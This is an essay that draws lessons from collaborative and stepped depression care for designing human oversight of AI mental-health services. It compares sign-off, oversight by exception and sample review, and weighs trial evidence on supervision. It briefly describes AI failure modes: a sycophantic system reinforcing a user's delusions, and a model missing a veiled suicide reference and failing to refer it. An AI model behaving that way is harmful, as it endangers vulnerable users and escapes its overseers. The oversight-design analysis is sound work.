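# Designing human oversight of AI in high-stakes care: lessons from collaborative and stepped care

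## Collaborative care, stepped care and the supervision of AI

Collaborative care is a way of treating depression and other common mental disorders in primary care. A doctor, a care manager and a consulting specialist share the work, with planned follow-up and symptom measurement. Stepped care is a related arrangement in which patients start on the least burdensome treatment likely to work and move to more intensive treatment if they do not improve. Because there are far more people with depression than specialists to treat them, both arrangements have a less specialised worker see the patients while a specialist supervises.

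AI systems now do some of that less specialised work, often for people who are ill or in distress. Someone has to decide who supervises these systems, how closely and with what information. Mental health services had to answer much the same questions about human workers.

Coventry, Hudson and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Effective Collaborative Care for Treatment of Depression*, counted a programme as collaborative care if it had a doctor working with at least one other health professional, a structured management plan, scheduled follow-up, and an organised way for the professionals to communicate, such as team meetings or shared records. They singled out as a key innovation the care manager, a non-doctor who works alongside a doctor and is supervised by a mental health specialist. In 38 of the 85 comparisons they reviewed, the care managers had no extensive mental health training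 beyond what the trial gave them.

The AIMS Center's *Collaborative Care Implementation Guide* (2024), a University of Washington manual for clinics adopting the model, describes the team in ordinary care as a patient and a primary care doctor. Collaborative care adds a care manager and a psychiatric consultant. The care manager keeps in regular contact with the patient, offers brief psychological treatment and alerts the doctor when the patient is not improving. The consultant (usually a psychiatrist, but in some American states a specialist nurse or physician assistant) advises on the care manager's patients, usually without seeing them or prescribing for them. The doctor still oversees the patient's overall care.

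### One patient's treatment

New care managers can learn the routine on a fictional patient, Mina Patil, in the AIMS Center's *AIMS Caseload Tracker Practice Scenario* (2023). Mina, a college student, sees her doctor about tiredness, headaches and an upset stomach. She scores 18 on a questionnaire, the PHQ-9.

The PHQ-9 is a depression scale on which patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, with mild depression starting at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. A score of 10 or more usually counts as clinically significant, but it does not establish a diagnosis. Among 580 primary care patients whom mental health professionals interviewed within two days of the questionnaire, those who scored 10 or more were split almost evenly among major depression, a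 lesser depressive disorder and no depressive disorder. Clinicians need to read the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, separately because a patient can have such thoughts and still have a modest total.

Mina meets the care manager during that first visit. A week later she scores 18 again, reports no thoughts of death or self-harm, and says the antidepressant citalopram helped her two years ago. She would rather take it again than find time for therapy. The care manager sets her one small task, playing the guitar for ten minutes twice a week, and warns her that most patients need at least one change of treatment before they get better. The care manager then enters her in the registry and flags her case for the consultant.

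A registry is a shared list of every patient on a caseload (the patients one worker is responsible for at a time), with their scores and last contact. Many clinics start with a spreadsheet. The team can sort the list to find patients who need attention, including those who have lost contact with the clinic. These patients are easier to miss in ordinary medical records, which staff open one at a time, usually when the patient comes in.

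Three days after the assessment, the care manager and the consultant hold their weekly caseload review, where they discuss selected patients from the registry. The University of Washington's *Guide to Preparing for Systematic Caseload Review* (2023) allots 40 to 45 minutes for five to seven patients, or roughly six to nine minutes each. The consultant, who has never met Mina, recommends 20 milligrams of citalopram a day based on her history. The recommendation goes to her doctor, who prescribes the drug.

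Mina then misses a telephone appointment. Nine days later the care manager finds her name on the registry's reminder page and rings her. Mina has started the tablets but sounds quite depressed, and she declines to go through the PHQ-9. At the end of June she comes in and scores 14. She does not feel much better and is surprised to hear that some of her symptoms have eased. By 11 July her score is 7, and the care manager moves her to monthly calls.

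If the score had stayed at 18, the care manager would have brought her back to the caseload review, and the consultant might have suggested a higher dose, a different drug or a course of brief therapy. The AIMS Center's *Principles of Collaborative Care* requires the team to keep changing the treatment of patients who are not improving until they reach their goals. Mina's own plan changes later. She does not answer calls in August and early September, and the care manager closes her case. In November her doctor reports that her symptoms have returned, worse than before, and that she stopped her tablets months ago. The doctor restarts the drug and asks the care manager to suggest brief behavioural treatment as well. In this teaching example, the dangerous periods are those when the patient supplies no data.

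### Least burden and self-correction

Collaborative care is mainly about who works with whom, while stepped care is about the order in which patients receive treatments. The two overlap, and the AIMS Center notes that people sometimes use "stepped care" to mean changing treatment until the patient's scores reach a target. England's national Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme, since renamed NHS Talking Therapies, was built on stepped care.

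*Reach Out* (Richards, Chellingsworth and colleagues, 2010), a training manual for supervisors in the English programme, sets out two principles of stepped care. The first, least burden, is that treatment should place as little burden as possible on the patient and the health system while still achieving the result. The second, self-correction, is that the service systematically measures each patient's progress and adjusts the intensity of treatment accordingly.

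In stepped care, a person with depression might start with a self-help book or an online course, move on to guided self-help with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, and reach individual therapy only if these fail. The practitioner has 45 days of training and is expected to complete treatment for around 250 patients a year, often by telephone. Richards and colleagues compare the role to that of a fitness trainer, who draws up the plan and keeps people motivated while they do the work themselves.

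"Burden" can mean the patient's time and inconvenience or the hours of scarce therapists, and a publicly funded service has good reason to favour the second meaning. The principle of least burden therefore needs to be paired with self-correction, because without a reliable way of moving people up to more intensive treatment, stepped care is only a cheaper form of care.

Services can correct a patient's level of care at the first assessment, when they may send the patient straight to a higher step, or at later reviews. Moving up someone who would have recovered anyway uses therapy that others are waiting for, while failing to move someone up can leave that person in a treatment that is not working. Stepped care therefore suits conditions in which a slow start does little harm, so it suits bulimia better than anorexia. Services can rely less on individual judgement by using an escalation trigger,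 a rule fixed in advance that sends a case to a human or to a higher level of care. The trigger could be a score that has not fallen by a set week, or any mention of suicide.

### AI services and vulnerable users

Some AI services coach patients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the American company Grow Therapy has run across about 350,000 conversations. Others take a patient's history for a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests Google's experimental system g-AMIE in this role, with actors playing the patients. Others renew or issue prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the rules that bar AI from this work, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue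 initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne.

The coaching tool is the closest of these to the lower steps of stepped care. Its designers call it a "coach", the same word Richards and colleagues use, and instruct it not to act as a therapist, diagnostician or prescriber. But its users are therapy patients, and instructions about its role do not control what they bring up.

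A vulnerable user is someone who could be seriously harmed by a wrong answer or no answer, and who may be poorly placed to notice the error or find help elsewhere. Suicide risk is the clearest example. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reviews research which found that earlier chatbots used as makeshift therapists often missed signs of suicidal thinking. In the same publication, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman lists provoked psychosis alongside suicide among the harms that evaluators should look for. Scult and colleagues recall that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, thought even brief exchanges with it could induce delusional thinking in ordinary people. A system that tends to agree with its user is particularly hazardous for someone already prone to delusions.

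Children and teenagers have less experience to help them recognize bad advice, and the adults responsible for them may not know about the conversation. Dependence is harder to detect, because a user can come to rely on a system instead of other people without any single exchange looking wrong. Grow Therapy's automated grading of test conversations includes a score for whether the coach encourages dependence.

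Some users have nobody else to turn to. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 review, cites World Health Organization figures of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people as the global median, and fewer than one per 100,000 in low-income countries. A missed crisis is worse when no clinician is backing up the AI, but oversight so slow or expensive that the service cannot run also leaves these people with nothing.

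A service also cannot permanently sort its users into vulnerable and safe when they sign up. Mina reported no suicidal thoughts in June, but by November she was more ill than when she first came in, and her June answers would have been a poor guide to her condition.

### Three forms of oversight

The human supervisor of a care worker or an AI system that deals with patients can step in at different moments.

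Under approval before release, a human must sign off each AI output before it takes effect. For example, g-AMIE takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which the patient receives only after a doctor has authorised them. Many clinicians regard something like this as the minimum. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* (2025) recommends that health professionals remain the primary decision-makers wherever chatbots are used in clinical care. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (2026) treats a human with final authority as a non-negotiable default.

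Under oversight by exception, the AI acts by itself and humans see only flagged or sampled cases. Scult and colleagues favor this form. They argue that people are poor at watching for rare errors, so a clinician who must read hundreds of mostly unremarkable conversations may miss the one that matters. The argument is serious, but three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and the paper does not compare the two forms directly. Oversight by exception also shifts the risk of missing an important case to whatever does the flagging. At Grow Therapy, that is another language model, which comes close to Kleinman's fear that AI systems will check one another by their own standards, with too little input from human experts.

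In later checking of a sample, a human reads some of the finished work to learn how often and how the system goes wrong. This may come too late for the patient in the sampled case. But if the sample includes unflagged cases, it can reveal what the flags miss, which services could otherwise find out only by reading everything. Services that run oversight by exception therefore have good reason to add it.

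Human services already use all three. Mina's prescription needed a doctor's signature, which is approval before release. Her case reached the consultant because the care manager flagged it, while hundreds of other contacts on the same caseload would never reach him. Richards and colleagues also have supervisors observe sessions or review notes and recordings, which amounts to checking a sample.

Which form of supervision is practical depends largely on how long an output can wait. A prescription can usually wait a day for a signature, but someone who is frightened at two in the morning needs a reply sooner, and a coach that held every message until a clinician woke up would lose most of its usefulness. Prior approval is therefore hardest to apply to the most urgent conversations, where an error could also do the most harm.

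### Why collaborative care is a candidate model

A clinician who supervises an AI service is responsible for many people they rarely meet. Ordinary medical supervision offers limited guidance on how to do this. Vedadi and colleagues drew inspiration from doctors who oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but found no standard protocol to copy because practice varies between jurisdictions and even between individuals.

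Collaborative care has a protocol that specifies a registry, a symptom scale, a regular meeting and a duty to act when scores do not fall. The AIMS Center lists skills that may be new to a psychiatric consultant, including treating patients without seeing them, planning with limited information and considering the needs of a whole population of patients. The consultant is supposed to cover one full-time care manager's caseload in two to three hours a week. There is also an unusual amount of evidence on the model. Coventry and colleagues drew on 74 randomised trials, all with human care managers.

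An AI system would take over some or all of the care manager's role in this design, but supervising it would differ from supervising a person. Richards and colleagues list five purposes of supervision: keeping treatment close to what trials have tested, managing cases, protecting patients, improving the worker's skills, and looking after the worker's own mental health. The first three apply to AI with little difficulty, and the last has no obvious counterpart. The fourth applies differently because correcting a care manager improves the care of one caseload, whereas a change to an AI system's instructions, including any mistake in it, can reach every user at once.

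Care managers also know things that never enter the registry. When Mina refused the questionnaire, the care manager could still hear how low she sounded and got her to agree to come in. A supervisor with only the scores would have seen that one was missing, but not how she was doing. An AI system might pick up the same signs from a user's writing or voice, but we cannot learn from trials of human care managers whether it would, or whether it would pass them on.

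## What the trials show about supervised care

Collaborative care relieves depression more than ordinary primary care does, but the average difference is small. Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimate in *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*. Instead of relying on published averages, they asked the teams behind 74 randomised trials for each patient's original data and obtained 35 datasets covering 20,046 people. Eighteen of these 35 trials took place in the United States and eleven in Europe.

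Four to six months after entering a trial, patients in collaborative care had depression scores 0.20 standard deviations lower than patients in usual care (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.26). The trials used different questionnaires, so the difference is given in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the standard deviation among patients starting treatment is about five points, so the difference is roughly one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient in collaborative care was doing better than about 58% of patients in usual care, compared with 50% if collaborative care had no effect.

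Patients in usual care are treated too, often with antidepressants, so the one-point gain is over what a family doctor already provides. The gain varied between trials by more than chance would produce. Some versions of collaborative care may therefore work better than others, and researchers have spent twenty years trying to find out why.

### Which parts carry the effect

Schillok and colleagues scored each programme on 20 items, such as whether it offered therapy from a manual or gave the care manager a specialist supervisor. They first grouped the items under a standard description of collaborative care, but scores for two of the groups were so closely correlated across trials that the model could not separate their effects. The team then used principal component analysis, which groups items according to how often they occur together, to derive four new components.

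| Component | Items it includes | Associated reduction in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic treatment strategy | Therapy from a manual, involvement of family or friends, coping skills, short counselling, contact every two to four weeks | 0.07 |
| Patient-centred care | Patient preferences, goal setting, a specialist supervisor, scheduled patient reviews, team meetings or written notes | 0.04 |
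| Measurement-based care | Contact at least every two weeks, shared medical records, emergency communication | 0.04 |
| Integrated mental healthcare | A care manager with a mental health background, treatment by a specialist, a relapse prevention plan | 0.04 |

The last column gives the reduction, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a programme's score on each component. Manual-based therapy and the involvement of family or friends had the most weight in the top row, and Schillok and colleagues recommend that services prioritise both.

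The component in the second row combines specialist supervision and scheduled reviews with goal setting and attention to the patient's cultural background. The 0.04 is for all of these together, so it doesn't show how much supervision contributes. The Mental Elf's *Collaborative care for depression*, a commentary by a clinician who worked on three of the trials, likewise notes that the data cannot show whether more frequent supervision led to better results.

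The component analysis is also exploratory. The team had not planned it when they registered their protocol, and turned to it only after their first grouping failed. A more serious problem is that the trials did not randomise the components. Each trial randomly assigned people to receive collaborative care or not, but offered much the same package to everyone who received it. To learn whether family involvement helps, Schillok and colleagues had to compare trials that included it with trials that did not, and those trials also differed in their countries, patients and staff. The component analysis therefore rests on 38 comparisons, even though the trials included 20,046 people.

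The ranking is also uncertain. Each of the four estimates has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could easily produce the gap between 0.07 and 0.04. The trials that contributed data also tested more intensive programmes than those that did not. Schillok's doctoral dissertation (2025), *Effective components of collaborative care for depression in primary care*, uses the same 35 datasets but reports significant associations for only two of the components, the therapeutic strategy and measurement-based care. The therapeutic strategy ranks first in both analyses, which is somewhat reassuring, but the results for the other components seem to depend on choices in the analysis.

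### The dispute over supervision

In 2006, supervision looked like one of the most important ingredients of collaborative care. In *Collaborative care for depression in primary care*, Bower, Gilbody and colleagues (2006) used meta-regression, which tests whether trials with a given feature tend to report larger effects. They wanted to examine 27 features, but the published reports described only eight consistently enough.

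Across 34 studies, the average benefit was 0.24 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.17 larger (0.002 to 0.337) in studies where care managers had regular, planned supervision than in those where supervision was irregular or absent. It was larger by a similar amount in studies where care managers had a mental health background. Adding psychological therapy to medication management made no clear difference. In *Collaborative care for depression*, Gilbody, Bower and colleagues (2006) reached much the same conclusions from 37 trials, many of which were among these 34 studies.

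Eight years later, Coventry and colleagues repeated the analysis with 84 comparisons and got different results. Programmes with psychological treatment did better by 0.11 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.20) after adjustment for other features. Scheduled supervision was associated with a benefit of 0.12 when examined alone, but this fell to 0.08 after adjustment, with an interval running from slight harm to a benefit of 0.19. The care manager's professional background was no longer associated with outcomes.

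The two reviews' results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Coventry and colleagues' joint analysis, the estimates for therapy and supervision are 0.11 and 0.08, and their intervals overlap almost completely. One interval narrowly excludes zero and the other narrowly includes it, but this is not evidence that therapy matters more than supervision. Bower and colleagues' result was just as fragile, since supervision fell just short of the usual threshold for significance when they analysed it alongside other features. Both reviews are compatible with a benefit from scheduled supervision of around a tenth of a standard deviation, and neither rules out a benefit close to zero.

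Supervision may matter most in programmes that include therapy. A care manager with a few days' training in a structured therapy probably needs someone to notice when sessions drift from the manual, whereas one who mainly asks about tablets may need less help. If so, an average across all programmes would understate the value of supervision in those that include therapy. None of these reviews reports a test of this.

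Coventry and colleagues' comparison is crude. It divides supervision into "scheduled" and "ad hoc", so a weekly review of every difficult case and a brief monthly telephone call would both count as scheduled. The comparison also does not show what would happen if a service removed supervision altogether. Bower and colleagues point out that meta-regression cannot detect that an ingredient is necessary if every trial includes it.

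Other research is only suggestive. In *Effectiveness of service linkages in primary mental health care*, Fuller, Perkins and colleagues (2011) sorted trials by how they connected primary care with other services. Thirteen of 16 trials that combined direct joint work, agreed guidelines and better communication improved patients' health. Two trials measured health after improving communication alone, and neither found an improvement. Two trials are very few, but this fits the common-sense view that passing information to a specialist does little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Research on supervising psychotherapists is not much further along. When Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) set out to pool it in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, they found no earlier quantitative review.

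A factorial trial could settle the matter by randomising care managers to offer structured therapy or not and, separately, to have scheduled or ad hoc supervision. This would show the effect of each and whether they reinforce each other. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 4,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08, and more because patients who share a care manager tend to have similar results. The largest trial in Schillok and colleagues' data had 2,486 patients. Service records are a cheaper but weaker source of evidence, and a study of registry data from Washington State looks more directly at when patients' cases reach a psychiatric consultant.

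### CADET, a trial built on the 2006 findings

Some of the researchers behind the 2006 reviews then designed a programme around the features shared by the more successful trials. Richards, Hill and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Clinical effectiveness of collaborative care for depression in UK primary care (CADET)*. They randomised general practices in Bristol, London and greater Manchester to collaborative or usual care and recruited 581 adults with depression.

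In the trial reported in *Cost-Effectiveness of Collaborative Care for Depression in UK Primary Care*, ten care managers saw the patients in the collaborative care group. They were psychological wellbeing practitioners, counsellors or nurses, and they received five days' extra training. *Collaborative Care Versus Consultation Liaison for Patients With Depression or Anxiety Disorders* reports that care managers in the Danish Collabri Flex trials had more training, with at least a year in cognitive behavioural therapy.

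Care managers were to contact each patient six to 12 times over 14 weeks, first face to face and then by telephone. They checked symptoms at every contact, advised on medication and taught behavioural activation, a short therapy that helps people resume activities they have been avoiding. They also updated the patient's doctor at least once a month.

A specialist, such as a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist, supervised each care manager weekly, and the two discussed every patient at least monthly. A computer system reminded them when a patient was due for discussion and alerted the supervisor to patients who were not responding to treatment.

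After four months, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 in the collaborative care group and 12.7 in the usual care group. Allowing for differences at the start, collaborative care lowered scores by 1.33 points more than usual care did (0.35 to 2.31), or 0.26 standard deviations. The gap was about the same at 12 months, when 56% of the collaborative care group scored below 10, compared with 40% of the usual care group. At that rate, one additional person would recover for every six or seven treated. Similar proportions of the two groups were taking antidepressants, so the benefit did not come from putting more people on medication.

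The researchers had hoped for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. They acknowledge that choosing ingredients from the better trials did not produce the larger effect they wanted, and 44% of the patients in collaborative care still had scores of 10 or more after a year. An effect of 0.4 is still possible, since the trial's confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.46. But the trial was a direct attempt to use the 2006 findings, and its result was ordinary for collaborative care. That is a reason to treat lists of "active ingredients", including the more recent ones that favour therapy, with some caution.

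CADET is evidence for the whole package of therapy, regular contact, monitoring and supervision, but it does not show how much the supervision contributed. The supervisors were senior members of the research team, who may have been more skilled or more committed than those an ordinary service could find. Patients also received less treatment than planned, averaging 5.6 sessions and about three hours in total, and 15% attended no sessions.

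The trial excluded people who were acutely suicidal, people with psychosis or bipolar disorder, and people whose main problem was alcohol or drugs. These exclusions are reasonable in a trial of a brief treatment for depression, but they leave out many of the people for whom a supervisor's mistake would be most dangerous. Such people may use an AI service that is open to the public.

### Suicidal thoughts

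Many trials of collaborative care measured suicidal thoughts. *Effectiveness of collaborative care in reducing suicidal ideation* (Grigoroglou, Van der Feltz-Cornelis and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual data from 28 of them, covering 11,165 patients. After four to six months, collaborative care had reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.11 standard deviations more than usual care (0.08 to 0.15). The reduction was 0.15 in programmes that included a recognised psychological treatment and 0.18 among patients over 65.

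The average fall in suicidal thoughts is good news, but it is weak evidence that supervision protects people in a crisis. Suicidal thoughts usually ease when depression does, so they could have fallen even if no care manager or supervisor recognised an emergency. The analysis measured suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than attempts or deaths, and only 28 of the 83 eligible trials contributed data.

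### Care managers without mental health training

An AI coach is not a mental health professional, so it matters whether care managers in collaborative care need to be. Bower and colleagues' results suggested that they do. Coventry and colleagues, with more than twice as many comparisons, found almost no difference between care managers with and without a mental health background. The later finding deserves more weight, although it also comes from comparisons between trials. Many of the care managers without a mental health background were nurses or pharmacists, who had plenty of experience with patients.

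Lay workers are a harder test of supervised care, and one trial in Goa, India, used lay health counsellors. The CADET researchers cite it as part of the evidence that collaborative care can work outside the United States. *Successful ingredients of effective Collaborative Care programs in low- and middle-income countries* (Whitfield, Owens and colleagues, 2023) includes the trial in its review of 20 collaborative care programmes in nine countries. The programmes treated conditions including depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, alcohol problems and epilepsy. Fourteen of the 20 produced significantly better results than their comparison groups. The successful ones tended to use standard treatment protocols, structure communication within the team and intensify treatment in steps.

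Counting significant results is a rough way to judge a model, because a small trial can miss a real benefit and journals are more likely to publish successes. Some of the reviewers also work at the AIMS Center, which trains clinics in collaborative care. Still, the programmes worked often enough in places with very few specialists to suggest that people without a clinical profession can do much of the care manager's job.

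Coventry and colleagues advise services that use care managers from outside mental health to take particular care to provide regular specialist supervision. The advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is thin. In their list of trials, 17 of the 38 comparisons with such care managers had only ad hoc supervision, including the Goa trial. Nobody has shown that supervision improves results more when the care manager knows less.

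### How far the findings apply to AI

Any lessons for AI from these trials are inferences, and they are strongest where an AI system's work would most resemble a care manager's. A CADET care manager made short calls, asked standard questions, followed a manual and sent updates to a doctor. An AI system can do versions of all these tasks, and a supervisor can oversee it from records, as a psychiatric consultant does. Structured therapy, the part of the job most strongly associated with improvement in the recent analyses, is also among the easier parts to write as instructions. And if care managers do not need a mental health background, the lack of one should not by itself rule out an AI system.

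An AI system would be easier to supervise than a care manager in one respect, because it can keep a full record of every conversation. The CADET researchers relied on care managers' own records of their contacts with patients, which they could not check. An AI system's supervisor could read what was said instead of relying on the system's account of it.

Finding time to read it all is difficult. Each CADET care manager treated an average of 28 trial patients, few enough for a supervisor to discuss each one every month. At six minutes per patient, the fastest pace the University of Washington's guide allows for, discussing 10,000 users would take 1,000 hours a month. That would occupy six or seven full-time supervisors who did nothing else. A service that reviews only a small fraction of its users has a different arrangement from the trial's, even if it uses the same terms and software.

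Ten care managers have different weaknesses, each confined to one caseload, and a supervisor who hears from several of them may notice that one handles drinking or self-harm differently from the rest. Copies of a single AI model are likely to share the same weaknesses, so the supervisor has no better-performing care manager to compare them with, and a mistake that appears in every conversation of a certain kind can come to look normal. A trial of one AI model is also, in effect, a trial of one care manager, and an update replaces every copy with an untested version.

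Supervision in collaborative care also relies on care managers to ask for help. CADET's alerts caught patients whose scores were not improving, but a care manager could also raise a case because something about the call had seemed wrong. Developers can instruct an AI system to refer cases it is unsure about, but its decision to refer depends on the same reading of the conversation as its reply. If the model takes a veiled reference to suicide for a joke, it will probably answer badly and fail to refer the case. Care managers can misread people too, but the patient's doctor may form a separate impression. This strengthens the case for escalation triggers and for reading a sample of unflagged conversations, since neither relies on the model's judgement.

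The trials are a poor guide to rare harms because they mostly measured average symptoms. CADET had 276 patients in its collaborative care group. Even if a group that size had no cases of some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 90, or more than 1,000 people in a service with 100,000 users. Supervision might prevent such harm without changing the average PHQ-9 score, so its weak association with symptoms is not a good argument for doing without supervision.

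Finally, patients may benefit from having a person who calls them, remembers the last conversation and would notice if they stopped answering. Schillok and colleagues did not measure trust or the relationship between doctor and patient, and they say that both may influence results. Meta-regression could not have isolated the effect of human contact because every programme provided it. In CADET, collaborative care raised patients' satisfaction by 0.52 standard deviations, twice its effect on depression, which may reflect the personal attention or just the extra help. If contact matters, a small amount may be enough, since most of CADET's sessions were by telephone. To find out whether an AI system could replace the care manager, researchers would have to randomise patients between human and AI care managers who used the same manual and had the same supervisors.

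## Choosing cases for review by schedule and by lack of progress

A supervisor who cannot discuss every patient every week needs a way to choose cases. In traditional supervision, workers bring the cases they want help with. When a mental health service opened in Doncaster, in northern England, in 2006, it used software to choose them instead.

Doncaster was one of two pilot sites for England's national therapy programme. In *Improving access to psychological therapy*, Clark, Layard and colleagues (2009) followed both sites through their first 13 months. Doncaster's 20 case managers guided patients through self-help workbooks, mostly by telephone, a job the programme later gave to psychological wellbeing practitioners. Calls lasted 22 minutes on average and began with the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 (a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21). The case manager typed the answers into a computer.

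Each case manager spent about an hour a week with a supervisor, a therapist trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). For each meeting, the software listed every patient who had a high score on either scale or had completed another four sessions. Case managers could also use their own judgement to consult a specialist about any patient on any day.

The score rule flags patients who are very ill now for review, and the session count eventually flags everyone else, including patients stuck just below the cut-off. Sessions were typically 12 days apart, so a patient would reach the fourth session about five weeks after the first.

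### The Reach Out rules

Richards and colleagues had pioneered this method in Doncaster, and their manual turned it into general rules for supervisors across England. Under Richards and colleagues' rules, the weekly meeting opens with the total number of patients on the worker's caseload. It then covers:

- any new patient
- every patient on the caseload at least once every four weeks
- patients whose level of risk is above a set threshold
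- patients whose scores are above a set threshold
- patients who are overdue for an appointment or have had no recent contact
- any patient with whom the worker wants help

The general rules leave the thresholds open, but a training exercise in the manual uses a score of 15 or more on either scale. Trainees receive at least 20 invented cases and must pick out the 10 to 12 that need discussion. A trainee who misses more than a fifth of those has not shown the skill. The University of Sheffield's *PWP Supervisor's Handbook* (2023) reproduces the same six rules, so trainees were still learning them 13 years later.

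The manual fixes the rules in advance because, with so many patients, it is "easy for cases to slip through the net and never be discussed". Neither the worker nor the supervisor should choose cases by preference. A worker may leave out a case because it seems to be going well, or because it is going badly and is embarrassing to talk about. A supervisor may prefer interesting cases.

Richards and colleagues call automatic selection "by far the most effective and safest way" to choose cases, but they don't compare it with selection by hand. They rely on the 2006 finding about scheduled supervision and on Doncaster's results. Separate evidence gives some reason to distrust workers' hunches, since therapists who deliver treatment over the internet predict its outcome less accurately than statistical models do. However, the therapists' ratings of how actively a patient takes part improve the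 models' predictions, which is a reason to keep the last rule on the list.

The rule about overdue patients fills a gap in the Doncaster software as Clark and colleagues describe it. Doncaster's case managers did chase patients who missed calls, but the software's two rules for drawing up the supervision list could leave out a patient who stopped attending. Such a patient would never reach the next fourth-session review and might have left with a low score.

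An AI service can likewise use a database query on dates and scores to select cases for review, instead of letting the model choose. The scores should also come from outside the model. In Doncaster, the case manager read out the questions and typed in the answers, so the software relied on the case manager to enter them accurately and honestly. Users of an AI service can fill in the form themselves, so the model doesn't need to estimate a score from the conversation.

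### What happened to Doncaster's patients

During the 13 months, 1,654 patients had at least two sessions and finished with the service. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.8 to 7.5. Of the 1,494 who started above the cut-off for depression or anxiety, 56% were below both cut-offs at their last session. In a follow-up survey about ten months later, the figure was 50%, but only half of the people the service approached took part.

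These are good results, but Doncaster had no control group, so Clark and colleagues compared them with recovery rates from other research. Among patients who had been ill for more than six months, 52% recovered, well above the 5% to 20% typical of people on waiting lists in trials. The comparison can't show whether treatment helped those who had fallen ill more recently, because 50% to 70% of such patients recover within months under ordinary care from a family doctor. The treatment probably worked for the patients who had been ill longer, but nobody can say how much the selection of cases for review contributed.

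The records show more about what happened when treatment failed. About 650 patients were still ill at their last session of guided self-help, and only 25 of them went on to CBT within the service. Many of the others had probably been discussed in supervision, since they had high scores or had reached a fourth session. But the service had filled the equivalent of only one and a half of its four funded CBT posts. It sent around 420 patients to outside counsellors and has no record of how they did.

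Newham, the other pilot site, had an explicit rule that patients should move up a step if they had not improved after four hours of guided self-help or eight hours of brief CBT. Of the 22 patients who were still ill at the end of guided self-help, seven went on to CBT, and most of the rest had dropped out. Identifying patients who need more treatment helps little if the service has no more to offer or the patients have already dropped out.

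### Why measurement has to be routine

Rules based on scores work only if the scores are collected. Doncaster asked for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, and 99.6% of patients with at least two sessions had a score at the end of treatment. It gave another symptom questionnaire, the CORE-OM, at the first session, every sixth session and the end, but only 6% of patients completed a final one. In Newham, the figures were 88% for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 and 56% for the CORE-OM.

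Many patients leave without warning, so a service that schedules a final measurement gets no final score for those who leave before that date. If it measures at every appointment instead, it can use the most recent score as the final one.

The two systems also let Clark and colleagues check how patients with missing data were doing, which services usually have to guess. They took the patients who had not completed the occasional questionnaires and looked up their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores in the every-session system. In all but one comparison, these patients had improved less than patients with complete data, whose average improvement, in standard deviations, was 1.7 times as large. Patients with missing data had also attended fewer sessions, which may be part of the reason.

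A service that averages scores only from the patients who answer will therefore tend to overestimate its results. A missing score is also weak evidence, usually that the patient is doing badly, and is a reason to put that patient on the review list.

The 99.6% completeness figure covers only patients who came at least twice. Another 877 people whose cases closed in the same period never had a session, and 571 had only one. Many of them had agreed with the service that they didn't need treatment, but about 370 never responded after their referral and about 190 dropped out after the first appointment. For anyone who dropped out later, the "final" score is from the last session they attended, so a patient who scored 12, stopped answering the telephone and then got much worse would still be counted as having complete data.

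Measuring every session costs an AI service almost nothing, but an AI coach has less influence over its users than a case manager who can make appointments and telephone patients. Somebody also has to review all the results together. *Implementation of collaborative care for depressive disorder treatment among accountable care organizations* (Newton, Busch and colleagues, 2021) reports survey results from 405 American groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Collaborative care includes a registry for tracking symptoms, but only 26% of the groups had one, while 71% reported using care managers and 58% a consulting mental health clinician.

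### Deadlines in Washington State's registry

Washington State has offered collaborative care through more than 100 community health centres since 2008. The centres' shared registry records when care managers contacted patients, what the patients scored and when a psychiatrist advised on the case, so it can be used to check whether patients do better when the team acts on time.

An analysis of 5,439 treatment episodes in the state's two largest counties examined two deadlines. The care manager was to contact the patient again within four weeks of their first meeting. If the patient had not improved by week 8, a psychiatric consultant was to discuss the case between weeks 8 and 12. All the patients started with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and they counted as improved if their score fell below 10 or by at least half within 24 weeks.

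Of the patients with an early second contact, 42.8% improved, compared with 34.4% of the others. After adjustment for severity, other illnesses and the clinic, the odds of improving (the number who improved divided by the number who did not) were 63% higher with early contact, an odds ratio of 1.63. These patients also improved sooner. Among those who were no better by week 8, 24.9% improved if a consultant discussed them in the next four weeks and 20.1% if not, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.44. Patients who had a consultation did not improve faster, and three-quarters of them were still no better at 24 weeks.

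The researchers did not assign these patients to prompt or late attention, and the two groups differed from the start. Care managers got back sooner to people who were more ill, which makes early contact look less useful than it is. Motivated patients are more likely both to keep an appointment and to recover, which makes early contact look more useful. The results were much the same after the researchers matched patients on everything the registry recorded, which did not include motivation.

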